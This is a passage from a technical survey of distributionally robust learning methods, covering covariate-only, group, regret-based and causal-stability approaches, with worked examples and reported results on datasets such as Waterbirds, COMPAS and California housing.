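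Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5 and the classes as groups. The group method had a lower worst-case error over class shares than ERM on seven datasets and tied with it on the eighth. On a letter-recognition task, it reduced worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. Unstructured f-divergence DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets, so by the first theorem its worst-case error cannot have been lower either, even over the ball it was designed for. The test used the same groups and radius as the training, which makes the group method's advantage less surprising.

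### The worst subpopulation of inputs

Covariate-only DRO removes the need to specify groups. The adversary chooses a distribution of X, and P(Y|X) stays fixed. In the version by Duchi and colleagues, the criterion is

min over f of sup over Q of E_{X∼Q}[ E[L | X] ],

where Q ranges over the input distributions of all subpopulations with a share of at least α. The inner expectation E[L|X] is the *conditional risk*, the expected loss at given inputs. It averages over the noise before the adversary makes its choice. The worst case is the conditional value at risk of this quantity:

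inf over η of { E[(E[L|X] − η)+]/α + η }.

In the two-type example, the conditional risk is either 0.25 or 0.5, so no choice of inputs can produce an error above 0.5.

Joint DRO with the same α gives an upper bound on this worst case, because any weighting of inputs is also a weighting of pairs. The bound also follows from the formulas, since (E[L|X] − η)+ is never larger than E[(L − η)+|X]. The two worst cases are equal if X determines Y. However, a model trained against the joint bound may use its capacity to fit noise.

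A user who expects only some inputs to shift, such as geographic location, can limit the adversary further. The formula stays the same, with location as X and all the other inputs counted as part of the outcome. This is more restrictive than it seems, because the distribution of the other inputs at each location must now stay fixed.

### Smoothness in place of repeated labels

To use the formula, we need the conditional risk at each x. If several people label each item, we can estimate it from their labels. With n inputs and m labels for each, the error of the estimated worst case is of order 1/√min(m, n) for bounded losses. But a patient has only one outcome, and often no two patients have the same inputs, so we can't estimate the conditional risk this way.

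Duchi and colleagues get around this by rewriting the average excess as

E[(E[L|X] − η)+] = sup over h of E[h(X)(L − η)],

where h is any function of the inputs with values between 0 and 1. It marks the inputs that the adversary selects. If h is unrestricted and no inputs repeat, the adversary can select exactly the rows with high losses, which is joint DRO again. They therefore require h to change gradually:

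|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ c · ‖x − x′‖.

To give weight to a row whose loss is high by chance, the adversary must now also give weight to neighbouring rows with lower losses, so the noise partly averages out. This is reasonable if the conditional risk is smooth. At c = 0 all rows get the same weight and the method reduces to ERM; as c grows it approaches joint DRO. The recommended version replaces the average excess with its root mean square, which gives an upper bound on the worst case and keeps the problem convex if the loss is convex.

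The error bound for this version shrinks slowly, at order n^(−1/(d+1)) for n rows and d inputs. With ten inputs, halving it would take 2,048 times as much data. The simulations were more encouraging. With 50 inputs, the method did worse than joint DRO only at 100 rows, and it beat both joint DRO and ERM once there were more than 1,000. It also tolerated an overestimate of the minority's size. When it was trained with α = 0.3 and the true share was 0.15, its loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model fitted with knowledge of the two groups.

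### A noisy majority and a quiet minority

The simulations build on a small example. For 85% of cases, X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = X + e, where e is standard normal. For the other 15%, X is uniform between −1 and 0 and Y = |X|, with no noise. The model predicts θX and the loss is the absolute error. The best slope is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority.

| Slope θ | Average loss | Minority's average loss | Worst 15% by inputs | Worst 15% by pairs |
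|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 2.09 |
| 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.89 |

Duchi and colleagues place the ERM solution at a slope of 1 and the most uniform performance near 0, but working out their formulas gives slopes of 0.66 for ERM and 0.38 for covariate-only DRO. Joint DRO does best at about 0.73, which is farther than ERM from the slope that suits the minority. At a slope of 1, three quarters of the worst 15% of pairs come from the noisy majority, where no slope can remove the noise. The worst 15% by inputs can also contain some majority cases, but most are minority cases far from zero.

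However, covariate-only DRO reduces the worst case over inputs just slightly, from 1.04 to 1.00. The predictor |x|, which no straight line through the origin can match, has a loss of 0 on the minority and 0.80 on the majority, so its worst case is 0.80. In this example, choosing a better model class helps far more than changing the training criterion.

### When covariate-only DRO makes no difference

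The same holds for any problem in which P(Y|X) is fixed and the model class contains the best predictor for each x. Let f\*(x) be the prediction with the lowest expected loss given X = x. For any other predictor f, by definition,

E[loss(f\*(x), Y) | X = x] ≤ E[loss(f(x), Y) | X = x] for every x.

Averaging both sides over any input distribution Q preserves the inequality, so f\* has the lowest risk under every Q and therefore the lowest worst-case risk over any set of input distributions. The majority and the minority don't conflict, because f\* can treat their inputs separately. For squared error, f\* is E[Y|X], the predictor that ERM approaches with enough data.

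Covariate-only DRO therefore matters when the model is misspecified (its class does not contain f\*) or when data are scarce. A misspecified model has to trade errors at some inputs for errors at others, and the criterion determines which inputs have the larger errors. With scarce data, ERM may fit rare inputs badly even if the model class is rich enough. Giving those inputs more weight can help, but it adds no information about them and makes the estimates noisier because they depend on fewer rows.

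The argument also shows that covariate-only DRO can fail when P(Y|X) changes. In the worked example with X1 and X2, the least-squares predictor equals E[Y|X1,X2] at the training value *a* = 1, so it is the covariate-only solution for every α. But changing *a* changes P(Y|X1,X2), which covariate-only DRO assumes is fixed, so the method gives no protection against this shift.

### Word pairs, wine and reoffending

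Duchi and colleagues also ran three tests on real data. All three used linear or quadratic models, which are likely to be misspecified, so the choice of criterion could affect the results.

In the first experiment, models predicted how similar two words are. Thirteen people had rated each pair from 0 to 10, so the researchers could estimate the conditional risk directly. They trained the models on 1,989 individual ratings with α = 0.3. All methods had a low average error, but on the worst 5% or so of the test set, ERM did little better than random prediction. Joint DRO nearly halved that error, and covariate-only DRO reduced it further. Joint DRO is therefore not always harmful in regression, even when it is more cautious than necessary.

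For the second test, they trained models of wine quality on 1,500 red wines and tested them on white wines. The theory doesn't cover this shift, since white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines and P(Y|X) may well differ. Covariate-only DRO still had lower losses than ERM and joint DRO, both on all white wines and on the worst subgroups of every size tested. This held for smoothness constants from 0.1 to 300. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of wine types, and the theory gives no reason to expect the same under other conditional shifts.

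The third test used COMPAS, a dataset of people convicted of crimes, to predict who would reoffend. The inputs included the demographic groups, but the models did not receive them as training targets. For each of seven attributes, such as sex or being young, the researchers divided people into two groups and recorded the higher of the two error rates. The table gives the range over the seven attributes, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The rows for constants of 10, 50 and 100 come from an earlier draft, *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong.

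| Method | Worse group's error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 37.5% to 44.6% |
| | **Change from ERM, in percentage points** |
| Joint DRO, root mean square excess | +4.0 to +10.9 |
| Joint DRO, average excess | +1.2 to +7.4 |
| Covariate-only DRO, c = 100 | +2.7 to +10.1 |
| Covariate-only DRO, c = 50 | +0.1 to +4.3 |
| Covariate-only DRO, c = 10 | −2.2 to +1.0 |
| Covariate-only DRO, c = 0.01 | −2.4 to +1.4 |
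| Covariate-only DRO, c = 0.001 | −2.6 to +0.4 |

Joint DRO raised the worse group's error for every attribute, as expected if it was fitting noisy labels. Covariate-only DRO approached the same poor results as c increased. At the two smallest values of c, it beat ERM on six of the seven attributes, mostly by 1 to 2.6 points, with margins of error of about 1 point.

The adversary may not have caused this improvement. At c = 0 the method is the same as ERM, so the gains should fade as c approaches 0, but the results were slightly better at c = 0.001 than at c = 0.01 for all seven attributes. Some other difference in how the models were fitted may account for part of the gain.

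### Bounded changes in P(Y|X)

In the COMPAS data, a fixed P(Y|X) is doubtful to begin with. Income and location may influence reoffending and differ between groups, but the inputs do not include them. Duchi and colleagues therefore add an unmeasured confounder C and let the adversary choose a subpopulation by X and C together. P(Y|X) can then change, because people with the same inputs can have a different mix of values of C. The user limits this change with a number δ:

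|E[L|X] − E[L|X,C]| ≤ δ.

That is, learning C would never change the expected loss at given inputs by more than δ. The worst case is then at most the covariate-only worst case plus δ, because changing the mix of C adds at most δ at each input, and the covariate-only adversary could already have chosen the same distribution of inputs. In the two-type example, δ = 0.1 limits the error in the worst 20% to 0.6, whereas joint DRO allows 1.

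During training, the adversary weights each row by a smooth function of its inputs plus an adjustment specific to that row, and δ limits the size of the adjustment. The method is covariate-only DRO at δ = 0 and approaches joint DRO as δ grows. In a simulation with a known confounder, larger assumed values of δ worked better when the confounder had more influence, and ERM and joint DRO both did worse than this method.

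An analyst cannot estimate δ from the data, because nobody measured C. In the pneumonia case, C would be admission to intensive care. An asthma patient's chance of death may depend heavily on it, so a realistic δ would be large and the guarantee weak. The bound is most useful when an expert can argue that the outcome depends only slightly on the missing variables.

### Moving unstable inputs more than stable ones

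An ordinary Wasserstein adversary can change P(Y|X) too, but it treats all inputs alike. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training*, instead charge the adversary a different price for moving each input:

cost of moving x to x′ = Σ_j w_j² (x_j − x′_j)², with every w_j ≥ 1.

The penalty for moving the outcome is infinite, so the adversary can change only the inputs. A high w_j makes the penalty for moving input j high, so the adversary mainly disturbs inputs with low weights. In the worked example, suppose the penalty is very high for moving X1 and low for moving X2. As the radius grows, the coefficient of X2 shrinks to zero while that of X1 goes to 1, which gives the stable predictor with an MSE of 1. If the penalties are equal, both coefficients eventually shrink to zero and the MSE rises to 2.

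*Stable adversarial learning* uses several training environments to learn a weight for each input, where a lower weight lets the adversary change that input more. It alternates between training the model against the adversary with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights to reduce the model's average loss across environments plus a multiple of the largest gap in loss between any two environments. If an input's relation to the outcome varies between environments, relying on that input tends to widen the gap, so its weight stays low. The method therefore needs training environments that differ in the relations that might change later.

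Liu and colleagues assume that the inputs split into stable ones S and unstable ones V, with E[Y|S,V] = E[Y|S] in every environment. This rules out inputs like X2, which is an effect of the outcome and helps predict it even when the stable inputs are known. Yet two of their simulations use such inputs, and the method does well in both. In one, with five stable and five unstable inputs, they trained on three environments and tested on seven others in which the unstable inputs were more weakly related to the outcome.

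| Method | Error in the first training environment | Error in the last test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.281 | 0.824 |
| Ordinary Wasserstein DRO | 0.282 | 1.165 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.287 | 0.504 |
| Stable adversarial learning | 0.324 | 0.458 |

Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a stable conditional distribution, performs nearly as well as stable adversarial learning here. Both use the environment labels, which ERM and ordinary Wasserstein DRO do not use, and this may explain much of their advantage. In a separate classification test with a radius of 10, ordinary Wasserstein DRO had 36% accuracy and gave its predicted class an average probability of only 0.504, while stable adversarial learning had 82% accuracy.

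On real data, Liu and colleagues predicted house prices in King County, in the United States, after training on houses built between 1900 and 1920. They grouped the houses into six periods by year built. Stable adversarial learning had the lowest average error across periods and the smallest variation, and it did better than the other methods from the third period onwards. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO and invariant risk minimisation did better in the first two periods, where the houses were most like the training data. In predicting income across ten demographic environments, stable adversarial learning did better than the other methods in almost all of them, but slightly worse in the first, which had supplied most of the training data.

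## Worst case over known groups, measured by loss, regret or gain

Stable adversarial learning has to know which environment each training row came from. *Group DRO* uses this knowledge more directly. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the known groups:

Q = Σ_g q_g P_g, where every q_g ≥ 0 and the q_g sum to 1.

Here P_g is the joint distribution of X and Y in group g, which might be a hospital, a period or a type of patient. Hu and colleagues' group method lets the shares q_g move only a limited distance from their training values. Group DRO has no such limit, so a group with 1% of the training rows may make up the whole target population. Both methods keep the distribution within each group fixed.

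### The worst mixture is a single group

The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, and an average can't exceed its largest term:

R_Q(f) = Σ_g q_g R_g(f) ≤ max_g R_g(f).

The adversary reaches this maximum by giving all the weight to the group with the highest risk, so the criterion reduces to

min over f of max over g of R_g(f).

If a model errs on 10% of patients in one hospital and 30% in another, its error rate on any mixture of the two populations is at most 30%. Its error rate could be higher at a third hospital with a different kind of patient.

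The user has to choose the groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define them by combining the label with an attribute that is correlated with it in the training data but may not be elsewhere. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on new backgrounds of water or land, usually the matching one, and each combination of bird type and background is one of four groups. Changing the proportions of these groups changes P(Y|X), because it changes the correlation between background and bird type. The model needs the group labels only during training.

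Grouping by outcome works well when the inputs nearly determine the outcome, as a photograph does the type of bird. It works less well for the pneumonia data. Suppose asthma were the only input and the groups were the four combinations of asthma and death. The adversary could choose a population where everyone died or one where everyone survived. With squared error, the min-max prediction would be a 50% chance of death for every patient, whatever the true rate.

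### The training algorithm

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues starts with a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a group at random and draw a training row from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that row, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

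With two groups at weight 0.5 and η = 0.1, a loss of 2 raises the chosen group's weight to 0.55. Groups whose losses stay high therefore come to dominate training. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at every iteration, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest achievable value shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The running time is within 5% of that of ordinary training.

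### Networks that fit every training row

A large neural network can bring its loss close to zero on every training row. It is then nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO, so changing the criterion can lower the training loss only slightly. The network may still do badly on new members of a small group. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, on CelebA (hair colour in photographs of celebrities, correlated with gender) and on MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another, correlated with words such as "never"). The smallest Waterbirds group had 56 of the 4,795 training images. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

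| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on weights | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so reducing errors in one group increases them in another. ERM then fits the small groups poorly. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but the penalty didn't. With early stopping, group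 DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

Accuracy also drops more from training to test in small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of rows in the group and C is a constant the user tunes. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) also finds a need for regularisation when applying a related reweighting method to a more recent language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A stronger penalty on the weights narrowed the range of validation losses across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) finds that group DRO generally corrects more than retraining only a network's last layer, but takes longer. On one artificial dataset, group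 DRO raised the share of minority cases classified correctly from almost none to about half, but lowered accuracy on the majority.

### Subtracting a baseline from each group's risk

Group DRO compares raw risks, which is a problem when some groups are harder to predict than others. A group with very noisy outcomes can have the highest risk under every reasonable predictor. Group DRO then minimizes that group's risk, even if doing so lowers it only slightly and greatly raises the risk for other groups.

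The usual remedy subtracts a baseline r_g from each group's risk:

min over f of max over g of { R_g(f) − r_g }.

Setting r_g = 0 gives the ordinary criterion. If r_g is the lowest risk that any predictor in the model class can achieve in group g, the criterion minimises the worst regret. A third choice is r_g = E_g[Y²], the squared error of always predicting zero. The *gain* of f is the amount by which it improves on that prediction:

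gain_g(f) = E_g[Y²] − E_g[(Y − f(X))²].

Minimising the largest value of R_g(f) − E_g[Y²] maximises the smallest gain. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced this criterion for linear regression in 2015 and called its solution the *maximin effect*.

With squared error, adding independent noise of variance v to a group's outcomes raises the group's risk, its lowest achievable risk and E_g[Y²] by v, so regret and gain do not change.

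Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two groups. In one group the outcome is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The user must choose a single prediction for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6.

| Prediction | Risk, constant group | Risk, noisy group | Worst regret | Smallest gain |
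|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | −0.24 |

The min-max criterion on risk chooses 0.6 because the worst-case risk is 0.26 there and 0.29 at 0.3. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 raises the error in the constant group by 0.21 and lowers it in the noisy group by 0.03. The regret and gain criteria both choose 0.3.

But regret and gain can lead to different models. Suppose X has mean 0 and variance 1 in two groups, Y equals X in one and 3X plus noise of variance 5 in the other, and the model predicts θX. The risks are (1 − θ)² and (3 − θ)² + 5. The larger risk is smallest at θ = 3, where the noisy group has the higher risk. The regrets are (1 − θ)² and (3 − θ)², and the larger one is smallest at θ = 2. The gains are 2θ − θ² and 6θ − θ². For positive θ the smaller gain is 2θ − θ², which is largest at θ = 1.

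Maximising the worst-case gain therefore favours the group with the weakest relation between inputs and outcome, because even the best predictor gains little there. If the slopes were −1 and 3, the maximin solution would be θ = 0, while minimising the worst-case regret would give θ = 1. More generally, for linear models with the same input distribution in every group, the maximin solution is the point closest to zero among all mixtures of the groups' coefficient vectors. *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data* (Guo, 2020) uses this property to look for variables whose effects have the same sign in every group. The criterion is cautious and may discard a variable that is very useful in most groups if its effect reverses in one.

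Regret can also mislead, because its baseline may be one that only a highly specialised predictor can reach, perhaps by overfitting. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, the lowest achievable risks are 0 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Predictor A has risks of 0.5 in the first group and 0.9 in the second, and predictor B has risks of slightly more than 0.5 in the first and exactly 0.4 in the second. A's regret is 0.5 in both groups, while B's largest regret is slightly more than 0.5, so the regret criterion prefers A and accepts an extra 0.5 of risk in the second group. The risk criterion chooses B, which seems clearly better. The risk of 0 in the first group comes from a third predictor, whose risk in the second group is 1.

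Using regret also requires estimating its baseline by fitting a separate best predictor for each group. Agarwal and Zhang show that this need not require much more data. If no distribution in the set makes any point more than B times as common as in training, the sampling error in the worst regret with n training examples is of order B/√n, or B/n for squared error with a convex model class.

For all three criteria, the worst case over mixtures of groups is still reached at a single group. For gain, the argument is the same as for risk. For regret, the lowest risk under a mixture is at least the average of the groups' lowest risks, because one predictor can't do better than a separate best predictor for each group. So the regret under a mixture is at most the average of the group regrets. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) proves this result.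 It also shows that when the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, the guarantees for regret and gain extend to any environment whose average outcome at each x is a fixed mixture of the training averages. For risk, this extension may fail if the noise variance differs between environments.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes quantile risk minimisation, which minimises a chosen quantile of the risks across environments instead of their maximum, so that one extreme environment has less influence.

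### The worked example with two environments

In the worked example, suppose the known groups are an environment with *a* = 0.5 and one with *a* = 1.5. A predictor b1X1 + b2X2 has

MSE(a) = (1 − b1 − ab2)² + (1 − ab2)² + b2²,

and the lowest possible MSE is 1/(1 + a²), which is 0.80 in the first environment and about 0.31 in the second.

| Predictor | MSE at a = 0.5 | MSE at a = 1.5 | Worst regret |
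|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8X1 + 0.4X2 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 0.583X1 + 0.403X2 | 0.846 | 0.354 | 0.046 |

The risk criterion selects 0.8X1 + 0.4X2. This is the best predictor at *a* = 0.5, where no predictor can have an error below 0.80, and its error at *a* = 1.5 is lower. Under the regret criterion, (X1 + X2)/2 is better than this predictor, because its error is 0.075 higher at *a* = 0.5 but about 0.1 lower at *a* = 1.5. The exact min-max-regret predictor is the last one in the table. The gain criterion selects the same predictor as the risk criterion here, since E[Y²] is 2 in both environments.

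None of the criteria selects the stable predictor, which uses X1 alone, because X2 is a useful measurement of Y in both environments. Ignoring X2 raises the MSE by 0.69 when *a* = 1.5. The same conclusions hold if *a* can take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. For fixed coefficients, MSE(a) is a convex quadratic in *a*, so it is highest at one end of the range, even though an environment with an intermediate *a* is not a mixture of the two groups. Each predictor in the table also has its highest regret at one end. The comparison would change if the range included zero, because X2 could then carry no information about Y.

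### Group DRO and reweighted training data

Group DRO works by shifting weight between groups, but when the group risks are differentiable, every solution is also a stationary point of the average loss under some fixed mixture of the groups. That is, a small change in the parameters has no first-order effect on that average. Słowik and Bottou (2022) prove this in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*. If no weighted average of the groups' gradients were zero, moving the parameters in some direction would lower every group's risk, including the highest, so the starting point could not have been a solution. Subtracting fixed baselines doesn't change the gradients, so the result also covers regret and gain.

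If the loss is convex in the parameters, a stationary point is a minimum, so ordinary training on the right mixture solves the min-max problem. In the worked example, the min-max predictor for risk is least squares with all the weight on *a* = 0.5, while the one for regret puts about 47% of the weight there. For any weighting of the two environments, least squares gives X2 a coefficient between about 0.39 and 0.46, so no choice of baselines could make the criterion select X1 alone.

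With non-convex losses, the stationary point may be a maximum of the weighted average. Słowik and Bottou construct two loss curves for which the larger of the two losses is smallest at w = 0, but their equal-weight average has a local maximum there. Training on that average would move w away from the solution. They suspect that very large networks often avoid this problem but say more evidence is needed.

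The paper also proves that, conversely, a minimum of any weighted average is a local solution of group DRO for some choice of baselines. The choice of baselines therefore matters as much as the choice of training weights, but most applications of DRO leave it implicit. The theorem doesn't give the weights in advance, because they depend on the solution.

A simple way to set the weights is to give every group an equal share. Sagawa and colleagues found that this came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% worst-group accuracy, against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ERM at 66.4% and group DRO at 77.7%. Idrissi and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, report better results for balancing. Subsampling or reweighting the groups and classes matched the best methods of the time, trained faster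 and needed no extra settings. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter most for choosing between trained models and less during training. A team that can label only a small validation set by group may therefore get much of the benefit of group labels.

### Shift within groups

Group DRO assumes that each group's training rows represent the group well, which is doubtful when a group has 56 images. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes a 2021 method, group-conditional DRO, that also reweights rows within each group. The extra reweighting helps if the user's groups miss part of a misleading correlation, but it can't produce cases that the training data lack.

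In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) let the adversary choose any mixture of the groups and then also move each point in a group g of size n_g by up to ε/√n_g, so points in small groups can move further. Labels stay fixed. They measure distance between features in the network's last hidden layer, because distances between raw pixels have little to do with what an image shows. At each step, the algorithm moves a point's features towards higher loss, updates the group weights as in group DRO, and then trains the model on the altered point. The objective is an upper bound on the true worst case, since some altered features may not correspond to any real image.

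This was tested by changing the smallest group between training and test. In CelebA, for example, the blond men had no glasses in training but wore them in the test.

| Dataset | Group DRO, worst group | Hierarchical set, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7% | 93.7% |
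| Coloured digits, original | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Coloured digits, shifted | 65.9% | 71.8% |

Group DRO falls by almost 30 points on CelebA, which shows how much it depends on the assumption of fixed groups. The hierarchical set recovers less than half of that drop. Waterbirds looks easier after the shift because the original dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. With corrected labels, both methods do better without the shift, as expected.

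### Mixing conditional models over known inputs

A mixture of groups changes P(X) and P(Y|X) together. Guo separates the two for cases in which the user has inputs from the target population but no outcomes. The adversary must keep the target's input distribution Q_X and can only mix the conditional distributions of the sources:

Q(X, Y) = Q_X(X) · Σ_g q_g P_g(Y|X).

Unlike covariate-only DRO, this method fixes the input distribution and lets the conditional distribution of the outcome vary. It is a min-max method, since the user prepares for the worst weights q_g, but it requires target inputs, so it is also partly a form of adaptation. If the inputs have the same distribution in every source and in the target, the uncertainty set is the same as that of group DRO.

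Guo fits a linear model in each source and maximises the smallest gain. The solution is a weighted average of the source coefficient vectors, and the weights depend on those vectors and on the covariance of the target inputs. The estimated weights need not be approximately normal even in large samples, so standard confidence intervals can be too narrow. Guo develops a sampling method to correct them. In data on yeast colonies grown in several media, Guo finds evidence that the gene KRE33 has a stable effect on growth. Some genetic variants with a clear effect in one medium have no significant maximin effect, because their effect vanishes or reverses in other media.

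The assumption that the target's conditional is a mixture of the source conditionals can fail even when the target lies between two sources. With sources at *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 1.5, the average outcome at *a* = 1 is 0.5X1 + 0.5X2, but no mixture gives X2 a coefficient above 0.46. When the inputs are distributed as they are at *a* = 1, the maximin choice is the best predictor for *a* = 1.5. Its MSE on the target is 0.56, slightly above the minimum of 0.5.

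*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* extends the idea to classification. The method learns one set of features from all the sources, fits a logistic regression on them for each source, and lets the adversary mix the resulting probabilities. The adversary can also shift the distribution of target inputs by a small Wasserstein distance, in case the target sample is too small to represent its population. With only one source, the method draws random subsamples, some of which may resemble hidden subpopulations, and treats them as separate sources.

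### Random forests for the highest risk

Most implementations of group DRO use neural networks, which are sensitive to their settings. Freni and colleagues instead adapt random forests, which average many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each. The method Freni and colleagues prefer grows the trees as usual, then recalculates the constants in each tree to minimise the highest risk across the training environments. This step is a convex problem because the regions stay fixed. The same step works for risk, regret and gain because they differ only by a constant for each environment.

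In a simulation with three environments, this reduced the highest MSE from 24.9 to 16.8, close to the theoretical minimum of 16.6, but raised the average MSE from 12.8 to 13.7. Recalculating all the constants after every split lowered the highest MSE slightly more but took almost 40 times as long. When all the environments were identical, the method closely matched an ordinary forest.

Freni and colleagues also predicted house values in California's 25 largest counties. They divided the counties into five regional blocks, trained on four and recorded the highest MSE among the five counties in the remaining block.

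| Held-out block | Ordinary forest | Maximum-risk forest | Group DRO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.768 |

The maximum-risk forest did best in four of the five blocks, and three of its improvements over the ordinary forest were statistically significant. It also had the lower maximum in 126 of 200 random choices of five test counties. The theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement, because the test counties need not be mixtures of the training counties. In block II, where errors were already low, guarding against the hardest training counties made the predictions worse. The type of model mattered more than the criterion on these data, since the neural network trained by group DRO did worse in every block than the ordinary forest, which was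 not trained for the worst case.

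## Conditional distributions that stay the same

Every criterion so far ranks predictors by their loss over a set of distributions. A stable predictor starts instead from a conditional distribution P(Y|Z), where Z is some of the inputs, that satisfies

P_e(Y|Z) = P_e′(Y|Z) for any two environments e and e′ under consideration.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria define stability this way in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (2022), the final version of *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (2019).

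The definition of a stable distribution does not involve a loss function or limit the size of a shift. In the worked example, P(Y|X1) is stable whether *a* varies by 0.1 or by 100, while the min-max predictor depends on the range of *a*. A user who has modelled the whole distribution can choose the loss later, and predict the mean for squared error or the median for absolute error. But the definition does not rank the stable distributions. P(Y) and P(Y|X1) are both stable, with MSEs of 2 and 1, so the user needs another rule to choose between them.

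### Causal graphs

To find stable distributions, we need to know which parts of the system can change. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. The graph summarises a structural model, which produces each variable from its direct causes and its own noise. If the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

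P(all variables) = product over V of P(V | direct causes of V).

Each factor is a *mechanism*. Environments differ in some mechanisms and share the rest. The worked example has the graph

X1 → Y → X2,

with the factors P(X1), P(Y|X1) and P(X2|Y). Only the last factor depends on *a*, so the arrow from Y to X2 is *unstable*. A double-headed arrow, as in Y ↔ X2, stands for an unrecorded common cause.

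If only other mechanisms change, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is one of the factors that stay fixed. A change elsewhere may make some values of the causes more common, but Y still responds to each value in the same way. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) relies on this fact, and requires that the data include every direct cause of Y and that no unrecorded variable affect both Y and one of those causes.

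Effects of Y are less safe as inputs. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y|X1,X2) ∝ P(Y|X1) P(X2|Y),

so conditioning on X2 brings in the factor that depends on *a*. If P(X2|Y) never changed, X2 would be a perfectly good input.

Conditioning on a common effect of Y and another variable can also destroy stability, even if the effect's own mechanism never changes. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of predicting lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use:

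smoking → lung cancer → chest pain ← aspirin ← smoking.

The data do not include smoking status, and hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers. Suppose that 10% of patients have lung cancer and that the probability of chest pain is as follows.

| | With aspirin | Without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No cancer | 0.05 | 0.2 |

In a hospital that never prescribes aspirin, a patient with chest pain has cancer with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. In a hospital that gives everyone aspirin, the probability is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. Aspirin does not affect cancer here, but it relieves most of the pain from other causes, so the remaining pain is a stronger sign of cancer.

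Adding aspirin to the inputs does not solve the problem, because aspirin use can depend on whether a patient smokes. Suppose a third of patients smoke, and the risk of cancer is 20% for smokers and 5% for nonsmokers. If doctors prescribe aspirin without regard to smoking, a patient with chest pain has cancer with probability 57% if they take aspirin and 31% if they don't. If all smokers and nobody else take aspirin, these probabilities become 75% and 17%.

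### The graphical test

The graph shows which inputs are safe without any such calculation. A *path* is a route between two variables along arrows, in either direction. Given the conditioning variables Z, a path is *active*, meaning that it can carry association, if every variable V in its interior meets one of these conditions:

- Two arrows on the path point into V, and Z contains V or something that V affects, directly or indirectly.
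- At most one arrow on the path points into V, and Z does not contain V.

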